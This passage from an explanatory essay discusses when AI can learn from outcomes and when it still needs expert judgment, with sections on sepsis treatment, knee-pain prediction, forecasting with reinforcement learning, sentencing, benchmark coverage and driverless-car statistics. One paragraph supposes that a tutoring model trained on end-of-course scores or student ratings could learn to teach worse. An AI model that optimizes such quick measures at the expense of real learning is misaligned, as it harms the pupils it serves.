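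*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's creators, made this objection. It also warned that very few patients may provide evidence about a new policy. If doctors agree with the model 70% of the time at each of the 18 four-hour steps in three days, only about 16 patients in 10,000 will have received its recommended treatment throughout ($0.7^{18} \approx 0.0016$). An impressive average outcome for the policy can then depend on a few patients.

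On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than the doctors gave. In 2023 the randomized trial CLOVERS compared a similar approach with more generous fluids in 1,563 patients. By day 90, 14.0% of the patients assigned to less fluid and 14.9% of those assigned to more had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. This suggests that any benefit from the general approach is small, although the trial didn't directly test the AI Clinician, which adjusts its doses to each patient.

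Randomized trials solve the problem of confounding by breaking the link between how sick patients are and what treatment they get, but they are slow and expensive. For intensive care, the relevant cost in the first of the three questions is the cost of a trial, because looking up who survived is cheap but doesn't show whether the treatment helped. Until someone runs a trial, doctors who know why their colleagues chose each treatment can at least say which important facts are missing from the records.

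### Outcomes that correct the experts

Sometimes an outcome contains information that expert labels leave out. Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on a scale from the 1950s, based on features such as joint narrowing. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade, and doctors have often looked for explanations outside the knee, such as stress.

*An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to predict how much pain patients reported from X-rays of their knees. Radiologists' standard grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black and other patients, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the grades missed. A network trained to copy the grades would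 probably not have learned to detect those signs.

This is one of the clearest cases in which expert judgments were the wrong target. The better data still came from people, but from patients who knew from experience something that the radiologists didn't. Silver and Sutton give the similar example of a person who reports how a cake tastes after eating it.

The study didn't test a treatment, so it doesn't show that knee surgery would relieve the pain the network predicted. It also doesn't identify exactly which image features the network used. Radiologists might identify them, and a new grading scale could then include them.

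### Slow answers

A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event next year has to wait a year to learn anything. Once the answer arrives, though, scoring is simple. The Brier score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

where $p$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

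Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by training on questions that have already closed and showing the model only news from before the answer was known. But a language model may have learned the answer from its training text. Only questions settled after that text ends are safe, so very few are available for a newly trained base model.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin et al., 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of prediction-market questions. The model became about as accurate as o1, then a leading OpenAI model. The paper modified GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, so that it no longer divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. With two forecasts per question, that division gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart they are. Without it, a terrible forecast is penalized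 more than a slightly worse one. The training needed no examples of forecasters' reasoning, though people had written the market's questions and settled the answers.

The best human forecasters were still more accurate than language models in October 2025. On ForecastBench, a continually updated test where lower scores are better, a group of them scored 0.081 after an adjustment for difficulty, while the best language model scored 0.101. The test's organizers projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

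Training on short-term forecasts may not help much with long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. They concluded that history is too complex to predict that far ahead. If they are right, machines will reach a similar limit. Showing that they are wrong would take decades of outcomes.

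Another way to deal with delay is to reward a result that arrives sooner, such as a pupil's score at the end of a course. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) tested this measure at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Less experienced professors tended to get better results in their own courses, but their students did worse in later, related ones. Students gave higher ratings to the professors who produced the better short-term results. A tutoring model trained on end-of-course scores or student ratings could therefore learn to teach worse. Someone has to follow pupils for long enough to find out which quick measures can be trusted.

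### Disagreements that data won't settle

Two judges can agree on every fact about a burglar, including the chance of another burglary, and still disagree about the sentence. One may think punishment should match the harm done, while the other cares mainly about rehabilitation. Data on new arrests could help them estimate how an extra year in prison affects reoffending, but not decide whether the burglar deserves that year.

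Some disagreement between judges is noise. The same judge may give different sentences for the same facts on different days, and averaging many decisions removes that variation but not differences in principle. Suppose 60 of 100 judges favor two years for the burglar and 40 favor six. The mean is 3.6 years, which none of them chose, while the median is two. Asking 10,000 more judges would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't settle whether to use the mean, the median or something else. A developer who trains a model on the average has chosen the mean, perhaps without anyone discussing it.

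Sentencing also raises a question of authority. Legislatures and appeal courts settle many of these disputes because the law gives them the power to do so, and a model that predicted reoffending perfectly still wouldn't have that power. So the case for keeping human judges doesn't depend on their predicting better than a model, and the bail study suggests that they predict worse.

People disagree about the quality of novels too, but less depends on their agreeing. A publisher can train a model on sales, and a reader who dislikes the result can buy a different book. Developers can let models serve different tastes in fiction. But a defendant can't choose a different court, and a legal system needs one answer for each case and reasons that the losing side can challenge.

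### Which jobs have benchmarks

Learning from outcomes requires some way to measure success, so existing benchmarks give a rough picture of where this has begun. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with a government list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. It uses a language model to match benchmark questions to tasks, and counts a task as covered if at least five questions involve it. Mercor sells evaluations and expert work, so it benefits if coverage looks poor.

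By this measure, benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage differs widely between fields:

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
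| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The totals are probably too low because Mercor left out benchmarks that the best models have already mastered, limited the number per field and included only benchmarks in which a model carries out a task. Mercor calls the results provisional and says that an incomplete list makes coverage look worse than it is.

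The legal figure is high even though lawyers often disagree, so ease of checking doesn't fully determine what benchmarks cover. Mercor found that they also tend to cover work where more money is at stake. They include many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work AI could affect just as much. Some of that clerical work should be easier to check, such as whether a form is complete. It is probably left out more because of what developers expect to sell than because of what a model could learn.

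### Which boundaries are moving

The range of work that can be learned from outcomes is growing fastest where people can make results easier to check. Proof assistants have done this for mathematics, and automated laboratories are doing it for protein binding. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, uses Hogarth's terms to argue that engineers should build "kind systems". Hospitals can apply the same idea by linking every scan to the patient's later diagnosis, which gives radiologists, and any model trained on the records, feedback that neither had before.

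Rare events become less of an obstacle as more machines do the work. Waymo's total rose from 170 million miles in December 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, or about 17 million a month. At that pace, it would pass 435 million miles in the spring of 2027. If there had been only one death by then, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles for cars as dangerous as human drivers, which is more than 40 years at Waymo's recent pace. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would have fewer deaths to count.

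However, better records don't always bring better feedback. IIHS points out that US regulators require companies to report driverless crashes but not the miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. In this case, legally requiring companies to report mileage would improve learning from outcomes more than a better algorithm would.

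A profession that can be learned from outcomes can also come to need expert judgment again. Kahneman and Klein list conditions for replacing judgment with an algorithm, including a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Tax law fails the last condition whenever a legislature rewrites it. A model trained on ten years of audits would have learned how the tax authority treated the old rules, but lawyers would have to judge the new ones until enough audits had finished.

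Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising algorithms that replace human judgment, but they cite evidence that people grow passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. A tax lawyer who approves a model's advice a thousand times without finding a mistake may miss the first mistake it makes after the law changes. Firms could counter this by adding known errors to the advice the lawyer reviews, which would also provide the quick, clear feedback that is rare in tax practice.
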